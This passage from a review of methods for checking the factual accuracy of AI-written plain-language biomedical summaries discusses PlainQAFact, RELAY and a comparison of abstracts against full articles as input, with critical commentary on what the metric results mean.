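The classifier is the weak point. If a summary falsely says that blood pressure fell in the metformin trial and the classifier mislabels this as an explanation, the program may find another trial in a textbook where blood pressure did fall, and accept the sentence. Such errors are probably frequent, because the annotators whose labels trained the classifier had a kappa of only 0.43 on this distinction.

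You and Guo report that PlainQAFact outperformed existing metrics in all their tests. For the main test, GPT-4o produced the incorrect summaries by making every sentence of a correct one false, which makes them much easier to detect than a summary with a single wrong result among ten correct sentences. You and Guo also tested PlainQAFact on 175 summaries of 25 full articles, but each of its models has an input limit of 512 tokens, which suits abstracts better than articles.

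Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, make the same split with newer models. They studied plain-language summaries of Cochrane abstracts that language models had adapted to individual readers. GPT-4o mini breaks each summary into single claims and sorts them into simplifications and explanations. GPT-5.2 then checks the simplifications against the abstract and the explanations against five passages retrieved from PubMed. Each claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

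| Summaries by GPT-5.2 | Claims checked against the abstract | Claims checked against PubMed passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same summary for all readers | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Adapted to the reader's survey answers | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Research papers rarely spell out basic facts, so five passages may well fail to support a correct definition, and the score of 0.64 doesn't mean that a third of the explanations are false. The drop to 0.51 could mean that adapted summaries contain more false explanations, or just more explanations of the kind that PubMed passages don't cover.

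Three medical annotators checked 77 of the claims, and the judge agreed with their majority on 70 (90.9%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 96%). Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 90%. Here too, raw agreement means little if nearly all of the claims were supported. The judge's task is much harder when the evidence comes from a search, but Chan and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two kinds of claim.

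They also report 60% agreement between the judge and the human majority on whether a whole summary introduces or reinforces biased framing of protected groups, which is a separate question from whether it contains factual errors. Pairs of annotators agreed on biased framing between 40% and 100% of the time.

Even true background can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. In another part of the study, 50 lay readers asked a chatbot about a review before reading a summary adapted to their questions. On average they understood these reviews better than ones with a standard expert-written summary, but five people scored more than one point out of twelve lower with the adapted summary. One of them had asked about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, while the review had found little or no effect. The reader then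 chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. With so few cases, the chatbot may not have caused the mistake, but checking each claim separately would miss this kind of problem.

### Abstracts or full articles as input

Most of the studies above use abstracts as sources. BioLaySumm, a series of shared tasks in which teams compete to write lay summaries of biomedical research, provides full articles from the journal *eLife* and the PLOS journals. Some teams use only the abstract, while others use the whole article or selected passages. *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, October 2026) compared using only the abstract with using the whole article under the same conditions. *eLife* articles average 14,046 tokens and their abstracts 217, while PLOS articles average 8,902 tokens and their abstracts 349.

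SummaC was already an established factuality metric in BioLaySumm work. Evgin and colleagues added LongDocFACTScore and FENICE, which, like SummaC, is based on entailment. They fine-tuned two small models of about one billion parameters on each of two kinds of input, abstracts and full articles. Each cell in the table gives the number for summaries written from abstracts first, then the number for summaries written from full articles.

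| Data and model | SummaC | FENICE | LongDocFACTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLOS, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.57 |
| PLOS, MobileLLM-Pro | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| *eLife*, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.67 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.60 |
| *eLife*, MobileLLM-Pro | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.61 |

Evgin and colleagues conclude that models produce better summaries overall from abstracts than from full articles, and that fine-tuning and inference together are 4.7 times faster. But their overall score averages eleven metrics, only three of which measure factuality, and the results on those three are mixed. Abstracts score higher on LongDocFACTScore in all four comparisons, full articles score higher on SummaC in three, and the FENICE results are evenly split.

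The paper doesn't specify whether the metrics compared the abstract-based summaries with the abstract or with the whole article. This could change the result, because a longer source gives SummaC more chances of a high score. Copying probably affects the result too. Qwen's summaries of full *eLife* articles have a nearly perfect SummaC score of 0.99, and they are also the hardest to read of the four fine-tuned sets for *eLife* on all four readability measures. Qwen may therefore have copied technical sentences instead of simplifying them, as Alpaca did in FactPICO.

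Summarizing from abstracts is faster, but it is unclear whether abstracts are enough for factual accuracy. In an earlier comparison that Evgin and colleagues cite, a model with eight billion parameters scored better on several metrics when given the full text. A summary written from the abstract can't include a side effect that only the full article reports. If the abstract gives a different number from the article, as biomedical abstracts sometimes do, the summary will repeat the abstract's number and still pass a check against the abstract.
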